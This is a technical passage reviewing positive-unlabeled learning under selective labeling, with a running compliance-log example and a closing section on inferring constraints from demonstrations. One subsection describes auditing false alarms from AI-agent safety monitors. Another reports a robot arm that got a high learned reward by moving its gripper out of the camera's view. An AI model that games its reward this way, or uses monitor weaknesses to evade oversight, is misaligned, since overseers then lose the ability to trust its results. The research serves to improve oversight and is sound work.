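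A short observation period is another cause, because some acts take longer to reach the log than others. Suppose an act enters the log when it gets its final sign-off, which takes one month on average for routine acts and twelve for closures. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of sign-off within t months is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait. After three months, the log contains 95% of routine acts and 22% of closures, and closures score 0.29. After twelve months, it contains nearly all routine acts and 63% of closures, and closures score 0.70. Waiting longer therefore helps, but adding more acts that are only three months old would not.

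Weng and Engelhard treat undiagnosed disease in this way. A patient's propensity is the chance of being diagnosed before follow-up ends. Their basic simulation had 4,000 patients. Half had the disease, and half of those were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Two recorded features determined who was sick, and two others determined how soon the sick patients were diagnosed. A model trained on the true disease status reached an AUC of 0.90, while the unbiased risk estimator, which assumes SCAR, reached 0.83.

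The size of the loss depended on how patients were followed up and how common the disease was. The estimator's AUC was 0.77 when all patients had follow-up periods of similar length and 0.88 when the periods varied widely. A log with records of many different ages should therefore be safer than one with a single cut-off date. AUC was 0.71 when most patients had the disease and 0.87 when few did, which is a problem for compliance data, where the known class is usually the large one. When the patients' features also affected how long doctors followed them, AUC was 0.72.

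Weng and Engelhard also varied which patients received a diagnosis first. AUC was 0.87 when the patients most likely to have the condition were diagnosed earliest, as in the caution pattern, and 0.79 when they were diagnosed latest.

### Testing whether the log is a random sample

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) introduces a statistical test of SCAR. The test uses a single set of acts, some of them logged, and a known π. Suppose the firm applies it to its 1,000 acts, of which staff logged 294 routine acts and 6 closures.

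1. The firm works out how many permitted acts are missing from the log. With π = 0.8 there are 800 permitted acts, so 500 are missing.
2. It trains a classifier to tell logged acts from unlogged ones and picks the 500 unlogged acts that look most like logged ones. These are the other 306 routine acts and the other 194 closures. Together with the log, they stand in for all permitted acts.
3. It compares the log with this reconstructed set. Closures make up 2% of the log and 25% of the set, a gap of 0.23.
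4. It draws many artificial logs at random from the set and measures the gap for each. Here chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.02. The firm rejects SCAR if fewer than 5% of the artificial logs have a gap as large as the real one.

Records usually have many features, so the test needs a way to combine them. Teisseyre and colleagues recommend calculating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, for each feature and adding up the results.

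The test correctly rejects SCAR for the firm, but only because the firm knows π. If the firm instead used 0.61, the estimate from its own selective log, it would look for only 312 missing acts and pick 306 routine acts and 6 closures. Closures would then make up 2% of both the reconstructed set and the log, so the test would not reject SCAR.

That verdict is consistent with the data, because a fair log would look exactly like this one if the norm forbade 188 of the 200 closures. Any selective log can be explained this way if π can be low enough, so no test can reject SCAR from the log and the pool without further information or assumptions. The audit of 200 random acts described earlier would be enough here, because even at 0.74, the low end of its range for π, closures make up 19% of the reconstructed set and the firm still rejects SCAR.

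Overestimating π causes false alarms because the reconstructed set then includes forbidden acts, whose absence from the log looks like selective logging. Teisseyre and colleagues found that overestimating π harmed the test more than underestimating π did.

With the correct π, the recommended version kept false alarms within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets. Its power to detect selective labeling varied much more. In one set of trials, the chance of a label depended on a single feature. In the moderate version, positives one unit above zero on that feature had a 73% chance of a label and those one unit below had a 27% chance. In the strong version the chances were 88% and 12%. In another set, the chance rose with how clearly positive an example looked, which is the caution pattern again. These are the proportions of trials in which the test detected the bias on four of the datasets:

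| Dataset | Single feature, moderate | Single feature, strong | Caution pattern, moderate | Caution pattern, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Wdbc | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Banknote | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Segment | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

On Segment, the test detected moderate caution about as often as it would raise a false alarm. A statistic based on how well a simple classifier separates the log from the reconstructed set did better there, detecting strong caution 79% of the time.

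Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a log is fair, and weakest for rare acts. If a log of 300 records omits a kind of act that makes up 1% of permitted conduct, the gap is only 0.01, which is well within chance variation. The recommended statistic is also computed for one feature at a time, so the test would not detect that a log with the right shares of closures and night-time acts has no night-time closures.

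The second step also has a weakness, because it picks the acts that most resemble the log as the most likely to be permitted. Teisseyre and colleagues justify this only under SCAR. When staff rarely log a permitted act, forbidden acts under a more frequently logged heading may take its place in the reconstructed set and hide part of the bias.

Teisseyre and colleagues note that missing a real bias is usually a more serious mistake than allowing for one that doesn't exist, because methods that allow for selective logging still work on an unbiased log. But when every positive had the same 50% chance of a label, a method that modeled the propensity took roughly 3 to 14 times as long to train as one that assumed SCAR. It was also less accurate on four of the seven datasets, by nine percentage points on one of them.

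*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) presents a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data and does not need a known class prior π. In the paper's experiments, the test reliably distinguished SCAR from feature-dependent labeling. For the firm, the test's result would depend on whether the assumptions that replace π suit the norm.

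### What happens when SCAR-based methods get selective labels

*A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski, 2026) gives the clearest results from 2026. It uses 12 datasets and makes the chance of a label depend on the feature with the highest variance. Positives are the majority in every dataset, as in most compliance data. One of the methods, LassoJoint, selects useful features and then estimates the classifier and a constant label frequency together, so it relies on SCAR. The clustering method divides the unlabeled examples into two groups and treats the group more similar to the labeled examples as positive.

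| Method | Average AUC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LassoJoint (assumes SCAR) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Treat every unlabeled example as negative | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Clustering | 0.73 | 0.71 |

LassoJoint was the best method at ranking examples but the worst at classifying them. On average, about 67% of the examples in these datasets were positive, so calling everything positive would have been more accurate than LassoJoint or the method that treats unlabeled examples as negative. When Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski assigned labels at random, LassoJoint gave the best results, which suggests that the selective labels caused its poor classification. A firm with a similar log could perhaps still use such scores to decide which acts to review first, but it shouldn't use them to block acts automatically.

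Dropping the SCAR assumption does not by itself solve the problem. In their follow-up on 14 datasets, Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski included a version of the spy technique, which does not require SCAR, but it rarely gave the best results.

Biased labeling can also make rankings worse. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, trained classifiers to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They put 90% of the labels on the digits 1, 3 and 5 and 10% on 7 and 9, so a 1, 3 or 5 was about six times as likely to be labeled as a 7 or 9. The ratio is 16 for the firm's routine acts and closures. On the digits, the non-negative estimator, nnPU, reached an AUC of 0.82, while a method that also assumes SCAR but optimizes the ranking directly reached 0.88.

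On a similar task with small photographs, nnPU scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Selective labels can't fully explain this, because the ranking method scored 0.86 on the same data. Kumagai and colleagues used only 25 to 100 labeled positives, and positives made up at most a fifth of the data, which also made the task harder for nnPU.

Another experiment used a version of the caution pattern, in which clearer positives were more likely to be labeled. The ranking method did better under this bias than under the first on four of six datasets, and about the same on the other two. On the digits, its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.88 under the first bias. This fits the proof that caution preserves the order, although the two biases may also have differed in strength.

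*PU-Bench* is an open-source benchmark that runs 18 methods on eight datasets. It lets the user vary how positives get their labels, so a firm can try its own logging pattern on known data.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, approached the problem through theory as well as experiments. They derive an upper bound on how far the usual risk estimates can be from the truth when labels are selective. If the largest possible penalty is 1, the bound includes the term

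$$2\pi \times \frac{\text{number of unlogged acts}}{\text{number of all acts}}$$

This term does not shrink as the data grow, unless the logged fraction grows too. For the firm's set of 300 logged and 700 unlogged acts, it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.12. No classifier's true risk exceeds 1, so the bound gives the firm no useful guarantee. This does not show that the actual error is large, because the bound is only an upper limit.

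In experiments with selective labels, the unbiased risk estimator made both kinds of error. On small photographs, it identified only 51% of the positives, which for a compliance log would mean forbidding about half of all permitted acts. On handwritten digits, it identified 97% of the positives, but 22% of the examples it classified as positive were negative. Giving more weight to labeled examples of kinds that were seldom labeled raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 79.3% on the photographs and from 85.2% to 92.3% on the digits.

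## Correcting for a selective log

If the firm knows that staff log 49% of routine acts but only 3% of closures of dead customers' accounts, it can correct for this difference without collecting new records.

### Weighting records by how rarely staff log them

*Inverse-propensity weighting* counts each record in proportion to one divided by its propensity. Relative to the average of 0.375, the propensity is 1.307 for routine acts and 0.08 for closures. Each routine record therefore counts 0.765 times and each closure 12.5 times:

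- Routine acts: 980 × 0.765 = 750
- Closures: 20 × 12.5 = 250

The weighted log has the same proportions as the random log, and closures score 1 again instead of 0.08.

The same idea repairs the unbiased risk estimator. As Bekker and colleagues explain, a logged act with propensity e stands for 1/e permitted acts, of which 1/e − 1 went unlogged. Their estimator counts the logged act 1/e times as permitted. It then takes 1/e − 1 acts back off the unlogged ones, which it otherwise treats as forbidden. With π = 0.8, the estimates for the firm's three rules are:

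| Rule | True risk | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid only disclosures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbid disclosures and closures | 0.2 | −0.168 | 0.2 |
| Permit everything | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without weights, the rule that stops staff from closing accounts looks best.

nnPU, which puts a floor under part of the estimate, gives that rule a risk of 0.016 and the correct rule a risk of 0, so it narrowly prefers the correct one. But this depends on π. If the firm uses 0.61, the estimate from its own selective log, the correct rule's risk rises to 0.19 and the wrong rule's stays near 0.01. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) reports a similar pattern on pictures of clothing with an uneven mix of labels. nnPU did badly there largely because the class prior was hard to estimate, and it was robust when it had the true one. An audit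 to pin down π may therefore be worth doing before any weighting.

Weighting makes the log less informative, because 20 records now make up a quarter of the weighted total. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 1,000 records carry about as much information as 270 drawn at random. Such a log would contain 14 closures or fewer about one time in ten by chance alone, and with 14 the score for closures drops to 0.75, which is below a cut-off of 0.9. If one of the 20 closures was actually a theft from a living customer, that mistake also counts 12.5 times. Weighting can't correct a log in which staff recorded no closures.

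Bekker and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is right on average when the propensities are right. They also give a limit on how far chance can move it, which Wang and colleagues repeat in *PUe*. By that limit, for 1,000 acts and penalties of at most 1, the estimate should be within 0.043 of the truth 95% of the time. The limit is too optimistic because its proof leaves out the size of the weights. When staff log 3% of 200 closures, chance variation in the number logged typically moves the estimate by 0.08 for the rule that forbids closures.

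### Finding the propensities

The firm knows the propensities if it set them itself, for instance by having auditors review a random 49% of routine acts and 3% of closures and log the ones that pass. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of a hospital with a protocol for whom to test. Doctors may test both healthy and ill patients but store only the positive results. The propensity is then the chance of getting a test. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats a related case, where people can respond only to items that a system shows them, and uses data on that exposure to correct the bias.

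Most logs come without a protocol, so the firm has to estimate the propensities, and errors matter most when the propensity is low. In the firm's single set of 1,000 acts, staff logged six closures. At the true propensity of 3%, these represent 200 closures, but an estimate of 2% would give 300 and an estimate of 4% would give 150. The same one-point error for routine acts would change their total of 600 by only about 12.

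Bekker and colleagues expect underestimates of the logging rate to do more harm than overestimates, and underestimates make the classifier too lax. Suppose 40% of the acts under a heading are permitted and staff log 3% of those, so that 1.2% of all acts under the heading are logged. If the firm thinks the logging rate is 2%, it divides 1.2% by 2%, and the heading scores 0.6 instead of 0.4 and passes.

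*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) sorts the labeled positives into clusters and estimates each cluster's share of the pool separately. If it splits the firm's log into routine acts and closures, the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to the correct π of 0.8 instead of 0.61. The firm can also calculate the relative propensities from these numbers. Routine acts have 980 records for 60% of the pool and closures have 20 records for 20%, so staff log routine acts about 16 times as readily as closures. The total is correct here because every kind of act in the example is either always permitted or never permitted. Violations inside a cluster would push its ceiling up, just as they do for a whole log.

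### Estimating propensity and permission together

Bekker and colleagues estimate the classifier and the propensities jointly. Their method requires the firm to first name the *propensity attributes*, the recorded features that affect logging, and there must be fewer of these than the classifier uses. This requirement is reasonable if the people who kept the log could not see some of the classifier's fields, or if the firm added those fields later.

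Suppose logging depends only on which desk handled the act. The front desk logs 49% of its permitted acts, and the bereavement desk, which does the closures, logs 3%. SCAR then holds within each desk, so the firm could run an ordinary SCAR method separately on each desk that has an anchor set.

But separate analyses waste information. Suppose 50 of the 200 disclosures happened at the bereavement desk. If disclosure were permitted, there would still be a 22% chance that this desk logged none of them, so its records alone can't show whether disclosure is permitted. The front desk's records can, because if disclosure were permitted, that desk would have logged more than 70 of its 150 disclosures. A joint model can use evidence from one desk to draw inferences about the other.

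The joint method uses *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the models:

1. The firm trains a first classifier that treats unlogged acts as forbidden, and uses its output to fit a first propensity model.
2. It works out how likely each unlogged act is to be permitted. If the classifier gives the act a chance f and the propensity model gives e, the answer is f(1 − e) / (1 − fe).
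3. It retrains the classifier, counting each unlogged act partly as permitted and partly as forbidden in those proportions. It also retrains the propensity model to predict logging, counting each unlogged act only to the extent that it is probably permitted.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the models settle.

For an unlogged act with f = 0.5, the correction lowers f to 0.34 if the front desk handled the act, but only to 0.49 if the bereavement desk did. The front desk logs half of the permitted acts it handles, so a missing entry is evidence that an act was not permitted, but it is hardly evidence when the bereavement desk handled the act, because that desk logs only 3%.

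The method is unreliable if the kind of act itself determines whether staff log it, as in the firm's original example. Disclosures would then form a group with no anchor, and a ban on them would fit the data as well as a logging rate of zero. Another wrong answer, that staff log every permitted act and everything else is forbidden, also fits perfectly. Bekker and Davis discourage that answer by shrinking the estimated propensities by 10% in each round. If permitted and forbidden acts overlap, Bekker and colleagues advise keeping the final propensities but retraining the classifier with the weighted risk estimator.

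Bekker and Davis tested their version on 12 tasks of sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The presence of three common words determined each positive post's chance of a label, which ranged from 12.5% to 73%. These are the average F₁ scores over the 12 tasks:

| Method | Average F₁ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with all true labels | 0.74 |
| EM with the true propensities | 0.69 |
| EM with estimated propensities | 0.69 |
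| SCAR with the true label frequency | 0.65 |
| SCAR with an estimated label frequency | 0.60 |
| A separate SCAR model for each combination of words | 0.38 |

Estimating the propensities cost almost nothing compared with knowing them, and splitting the data into separate problems was disastrous.

Bekker and colleagues then used eight datasets, to which they added artificial features that set propensities between 20% and 80%. EM ranked examples significantly better than two SCAR methods based on KM2 and TIcE, and its propensity estimates were accurate on every dataset but one. Treating every unlabeled example as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods.

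In both studies, the method was given the set of features that drove labeling, which a firm may not know. The highest propensity in the second study was also only four times the lowest, compared with 16 times for the firm. Kumagai and colleagues add that EM methods are not guaranteed to find the true classifier.

### Learned weights and confidence scores

Wang and colleagues first presented PUe in 2023 and released it as a preprint in July 2026. It trains a neural network to predict which acts are in the log, weights each record by one over the network's output, and divides the weights by their sum. The division cancels any error that scales all the propensities equally. If the firm's estimates were all half the true values, the raw weights would imply 1,600 permitted acts in a set of 1,000, but the weights would still be in the right proportions. On handwritten digits with selective labels,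 nnPU classified 87.8% correctly without weights, 91.0% with raw weights and 92.5% with normalized weights.

However, the network estimates the chance that an act is in the log, not the propensity itself. That chance is the propensity multiplied by the chance that the act is permitted. If the company that restricts gifts in the earlier example has a pool of 100 pens, 100 lunches and 100 concert tickets, its log has 50 pens, 24 lunches and 6 tickets. One over the chance of being in the log is 2 for pens, 4.2 for lunches and 16.7 for tickets, so each kind of gift counts as 100 in the weighted log. The weighted log then matches the pool, and all three kinds get the same score, although 40% of the tickets are forbidden. PUe's weights are right only where each recorded type of act is always permitted or always forbidden.

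Its safeguard against memorizing the log also looks weak. A penalty keeps the sum of the network's outputs close to the number of logged acts, but a network that memorized the log would match that number exactly by outputting 1 for every logged act and 0 for every other act.

PUe helped most when the labels were moderately skewed. Wang and colleagues tested it on photographs of four kinds of vehicle with 1,000 labels. When they spread the labels evenly, PUe made no difference. When one kind had 72% of the labels, the best method's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.0%. When one kind had 86% and another had 20 labels, the same number as the firm's closures, the best method's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.2%. On brain images of Alzheimer's patients and others, where nobody knew the selection pattern, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.8 points, roughly the size of the variation between runs.

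Kumagai and colleagues supply the missing factor, a confidence score for each logged act that is ideally the probability that an act with those features is permitted. Each act's weight is its confidence divided by its chance of being in the log, and this weight equals one over the true propensity. For the gifts, the weights become 2, 3.3 and 10, and the weighted log has 100 pens, 80 lunches and 60 tickets, the true numbers of permitted gifts.

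The confidence could be the average vote of several reviewers. If the reviewers rate everything too high but keep the acts in the right order, the best achievable ranking stays the same. But the resulting scores are only good for ranking, so the firm can't directly apply a cut-off based on costs. To keep training stable, the method treats any logging probability below 1% as 1%, so it still underweights acts that staff log once in a thousand times.

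The gains over a ranking method that assumes SCAR were modest. Average AUC was 0.898 against 0.883 on handwritten digits, and 0.864 against 0.862 on small photographs. The confidence scores in these tests came from a classifier trained on 10,000 examples with true labels for both classes, which a firm without labeled violations doesn't have. When Kumagai and colleagues used people's votes on photographs instead, the scores didn't improve AUC (0.599 with them, 0.600 without) because the average confidence was close to 1. A compliance log would probably have the same problem, since reviewers have already approved everything in it.

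### Assuming only that logging keeps the ranking

Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, do not use propensities. They assume that the more likely a type of act is to be permitted, the more likely it is to be in the log. A model can then learn scores that rank acts correctly even though the values are wrong, and the firm only has to choose a threshold.

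If the firm knows that π is 0.8, it can permit the highest-scoring 80% of its pool. With its actual log, routine acts score 1.31, closures 0.08 and disclosures 0. The top 80% is therefore the 600 routine acts and the 200 closures, and every verdict is correct. The caution pattern also preserves the ranking.

Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data via Threshold Calibration*, also avoid estimating propensities. They rely on a new assumption about labeling, which they show is more general than several common ones. They report that their method predicts better and runs faster than existing methods.

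The ranking breaks down if a few violations get into the log. Suppose the log has 950 routine acts, 20 closures and 30 undetected disclosures:

- Routine acts: 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.27
- Disclosures: 0.8 × 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.12
- Closures: 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.08

Permitting the top 80% of the pool now allows all 200 disclosures and forbids all 200 closures. No other threshold helps, because any threshold that allows closures also allows disclosures. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) points out that Kato and colleagues' method assumes that every labeled example really is positive.

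Learned weights would do no better with this log. PUe's network would learn that staff seldom log closures or disclosures, and would weight both up until all three kinds of act scored 0.8. Clustering could count disclosures as a third permitted subtype. Nothing in the log or the pool justifies raising closures from 0.08 to 1 while leaving disclosures at 0.12, so the firm has to look at the records themselves. It should start with the rare kinds, which get the largest weights, and here that means checking only 50 records.

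### False alarms from AI-agent safety monitors

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, applied PU learning to a log that violates SCAR by construction. A safety monitor reads the record of an AI agent's actions during a task and raises an alarm if the run looks unsafe. The monitors were cautious, and 39% to 58% of their alarms, depending on the setting, came from safe runs. Yan and colleagues wanted to rank the alarms so reviewers would see the false ones first.

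Safe runs are the permitted class here. The log consists of runs that the monitor passed and that were verified as safe, and the comparison pool consists of runs that the monitor flagged. Any safe run in the pool therefore had a propensity of zero, meaning it had no chance of entering the log, and weighting cannot correct for that.

The study combined two benchmarks with three families of monitors in four settings. Each setting had 40 verified-safe runs and 249 to 949 unlabeled alarms for training. The methods then ranked 510 other alarms, 239 of them false. Yan and colleagues used the true labels of those 510 only to score the rankings. Their main measure was average precision, which is high when false alarms rank near the top. A random order would score about 49.

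| Method | Average precision | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 53.4 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| nnPU | 53.4 | 12.7 | 52.3 |
| EM with propensities | 54.1 | 12.0 | 52.0 |
| One-class SVM | 57.7 | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Language model judging each run afresh | 57.8 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method tested | 59.2 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
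| Adapted method | 64.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

nnPU added nothing to the monitor's own score, and modeling the selection with EM added less than a point. The one-class SVM, which ignores the unlabeled alarms, beat six of the eight existing PU methods. With a log this selective, the comparison with the pool often did more harm than good, probably because it taught the models to repeat the monitor's decisions.

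A badly wrong π may also have worsened the existing methods' results. Yan and colleagues set this parameter by comparing how many alarms and how many verified-safe runs fell in the region that looked most like the safe runs. This gave values between 1% and 2.4%, which they don't present as estimates of the true share, which was 39% to 58%. They also tried values up to eight times as high, all below 20%. The results therefore don't show how well nnPU would have done with the right π.

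The adapted method first trains a classifier to tell the verified-safe runs from the alarms. The classifier's boundary reflects what the monitor flags, which is different from what is unsafe. The method then shifts its representation of each safe run toward that boundary, so that the run looks more like one the monitor nearly flagged. When the shift is doubtful, the method relies less on the shifted version. It also gives less weight to negative examples that are plausibly false alarms.

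These changes raised average precision from 58.4 to 60.4. Training one model to reproduce the typical ranking of three others raised it to 61.9, and a final adjustment based on how similar the runs are raised it to 64.4. Only the first step deals directly with the monitor's selection, and it produced about a third of the total improvement.

In a larger test with two monitors, 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. Average precision was 17.0 for the monitors' own scores, about what a random order would give. It was 19.4 for nnPU, 24.4 for PULDA and 28.7 for the adapted method. Reviewers checking the top 5% of each ranking, about 200 alarms, would have found 94 false alarms with the adapted method, 66 with PULDA and 34 with the monitors' scores.

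More than half of the alarms at the top of the adapted method's list were therefore genuine. Reviewers lose some time checking them, but dismissing them automatically would have let over 100 unsafe runs through. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only for human review and leave the monitor's decisions unchanged.

The adapted method improved with more verified-safe runs. Its average precision in the four original settings was 59.3 with 10 runs per setting, 64.4 with 40 and 66.5 with 80. The monitor had passed all of these runs. A team able to verify 40 runs could instead check 40 randomly chosen alarms. At the rates in this study, about 19 of them would be false alarms, and those would be a representative sample of the runs the team is trying to find.

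## Inferring constraints from sequences of actions

A small log may contain neither closures of dead customers' accounts nor address disclosures, and we can't tell from counts alone which is prohibited. It helps to know what the clerks wanted. Suppose they want to finish calls quickly. Closing an account takes 40 minutes of paperwork, which is enough to explain why clerks seldom do it, even without a rule against it. Reading a customer's address to her angry brother would end the call in ten seconds, yet clerks spend five minutes explaining why they can't. A prohibition would explain why they accept the longer call.

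To use this kind of evidence, the firm needs records of whole sequences, because an isolated record of a refusal doesn't show what the clerk gave up. The firm also has to state what the clerks were trying to achieve.

### A better path that nobody takes

Suppose the direct route from a gate to an office door crosses a lawn and takes 10 steps, while the paved path around the lawn takes 14. The two routes share their first three and last three steps. A camera records 20 people, and all of them take the path.

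*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns this into a calculation. It assumes people choose better routes more often, but not always. The probability of a permitted route is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, and a forbidden route has probability zero. If each step reduces the total reward by one, people should choose the shortcut e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the path. The chance that all 20 people take the path is then about 10⁻³⁵ if the lawn is open and 1 if it is closed.

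The method ranks possible prohibitions by how much they raise the probability of what people did. A ban on wading through a pond behind the office would not raise it, because no good route to the door goes through the pond. The 20 walkers' routes are therefore no evidence of whether wading is banned. This kind of inference can reveal a prohibition only if somebody has to give up a better option to obey it.

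Detours around a lawn also don't show which part of it is forbidden. Peng and Billard describe the algorithm as adding only as many forbidden states as it needs to explain the demonstrations. One forbidden strip across the lawn would explain every detour, so the algorithm would treat the rest of the lawn as permitted even if the whole lawn is off-limits.

This idea has grown into a field called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible by improving its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone seems to pursue from their behavior. The constrained version usually assumes the reward is known and infers the limits on behavior instead. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the main task is often easy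 to specify as a simple reward, so only the limits must be learned from demonstrations. Its method trains a policy to maximize reward, then uses a neural network to identify states that distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrators'. It treats those states as forbidden, retrains the policy to avoid them, and repeats the process.

This is close to PU learning, with the demonstrations as the log and the policy's behavior as the pool. But training pushes every state in the pool toward "forbidden", including those the demonstrators also visit. It would push the six shared steps on the way to the office toward both "allowed" and "forbidden". When Peng and Billard ran the method, it classified some demonstrated states as forbidden.

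Judging whole sequences at once causes a different problem in methods that multiply the safety estimates of all the steps. If each of 50 steps is 98% likely to be safe, the product is only 36%, so a long and harmless sequence looks dangerous. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) notes that this can make agents too cautious. A large enough reward can also have the opposite effect and lead agents to take steps that are as likely to be unsafe as safe. The paper's method learns a value for each step that combines reward and safety, without trying to recover the constraints. It discourages agents from valuing undemonstrated steps more highly than the nearest demonstrated ones.

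### Treating the learner's own behavior as unlabeled

PU learning entered this area through work on rewards. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular way to train robots from demonstrations, a classifier called the *discriminator* is trained to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's. The policy is rewarded for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, pointed out that this trains the discriminator to treat everything the policy does as bad, even after the policy has learned the task. The discriminator can then distinguish the two only by irrelevant details such as the lighting. Xu and Denil instead treated the policy's behavior as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, and trained the discriminator with nnPU.

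In one test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object while the discriminator evaluated camera images. As training continued, the standard discriminator recognized fewer and fewer of the expert demonstrations that Xu and Denil had held back from training, while the PU version kept recognizing all of them. The PU version also did better when the other objects on the table differed in shape between the demonstrations and the robot's training, which the discriminator could easily have exploited.

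The weak point was π, which here is the share of successes in the pool. It rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting, while the discriminator classified everything as failure at low values and as success at high ones. Under SCAR, a classifier that assumes 0.5 accepts a kind of state if the true success rate for that kind of state is above the pool's overall rate. The classifier is therefore too lenient early on, when the pool's rate might be 10%, and too strict later, when it might be 80%.

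Xu and Denil concede that fixing the value is "not a strictly correct thing to do". In the 2020 version, they add that their method does not fully prevent overfitting and that its performance on the robot-arm tasks tended to decline eventually. They suspect that nnPU works less well on a pool that keeps changing than on a fixed one.

PU learning has also been used to decide where a learned reward can be trusted. In one case, a robot arm dropped the object, moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and still received a high predicted reward. A discriminator trained with the known-reward states as positives classified this situation as unfamiliar and canceled the reward. However, labeling a state as successful doesn't establish that the behavior was permitted, because a robot can complete a task by forbidden means.

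### Comparing demonstrations with a reward-seeking policy

Peng and Billard applied PU learning directly to constraints in two 2024 methods, the first of which was, to their knowledge, the earliest to do so. The first method's pool contains only trajectories of the reward-seeking policy that earn at least as much as the demonstration from the same starting point, or at least 5% more in two of the three tasks. If the demonstrator did as well as the constraints allow, a trajectory that earns more must contain a violation, but most of its states may still be permitted. A network learns to distinguish states in the log from states in the pool, and the method forbids every state that scores below half the label frequency, a threshold that follows from Elkan and Noto's work.

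SCAR here means that the demonstrators and the policy visit permitted places in the same proportions. A constraint that forces people to take a detour breaks this assumption. On the way to the office, each shared step makes up 1/14 of the log and 1/10 of the pool. If the four lawn steps are forbidden, π is 0.6, and comparing shares gives each shared step a score of

$$0.6 \times \frac{1/14}{1/10} = 0.43$$

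A cut-off of one half would forbid steps that everyone takes. The detour makes up more than half of the log but is missing from the pool, so the shared steps look rarer in the log than they should.

A lower cut would fix this. Peng and Billard set theirs by hand, at 0.2 in two tasks and 0.3 in the third. Their formula sets the cut at half the label frequency, which can't produce a value as low as 0.2. Training gives the demonstrations and the pool equal total weight, so the demonstrations make up at least half of the permitted data. The label frequency is therefore at least 0.5, and the cut at least 0.25. The hand-set value probably makes up for the failure of SCAR. A firm could tune its cut like this only if it already knew some of what is forbidden.

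The pool also changes between rounds. Once the policy has learned to stay off the lawn, its new trajectories contain no lawn steps, and the network can start to classify those steps as permitted again. In each round, Peng and Billard therefore take the pool states that the network forbids, store the lowest-scoring fifth to half of them, and keep training on those.

In one simulated task, a robot had to stay between two straight walls, and in another it had to get around an irregular obstacle. In both, their method recovered the forbidden region more accurately than the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and violated the true constraint less often. On a third task, with a single straight wall, the two methods performed about equally well.

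Peng and Billard also re-ran an experiment from that earlier paper, in which a plain classifier had earned less reward than the paper's method. They found that both had learned equally accurate constraints, and that the gap in reward came from how the robot's policy was penalized during training. Lowering the plain classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 closed the gap. A robot's performance under a learned constraint is therefore only indirect evidence that the constraint is correct.

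### Choosing forbidden states by distance

For their second method, Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, dropped SCAR, which they now said "could be unrealistic". They used a two-step method instead, and each round works like this:

1. Train a policy to earn reward within the constraint learned so far, and run it from the starting points of the demonstrations.
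2. Keep the trajectories that earn more than the matching demonstration, allowing for demonstrators who fall slightly short of the best possible result.
3. Measure how far each state on these trajectories is from the nearest demonstrated state. States beyond a chosen distance count as reliably forbidden.
4. From each trajectory, add the state closest to the reliably forbidden ones, which moves the boundary nearer to the demonstrations.
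5. Train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and all the reliably forbidden states found so far.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target in three-dimensional space without hitting tall cylinders. The method learned from ten demonstrations. On average it found 94% of the forbidden region, and the resulting policy violated the true constraint in about 0.5% of its steps. But only 48% of the learned region was actually forbidden, so it was about twice as large as the true one. A different way of steering the arm reduced violations to 0.15% of steps, but only 42% of the region learned that way was actually forbidden.

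For a robot arm with plenty of room, this excess may only make the route slightly longer. If human conduct were spread evenly over the space of possible acts, a norm classifier with the same figures would block more permitted acts than forbidden ones. This would not be apparent from the low violation rate, because a policy can avoid violations by avoiding many permitted acts as well.

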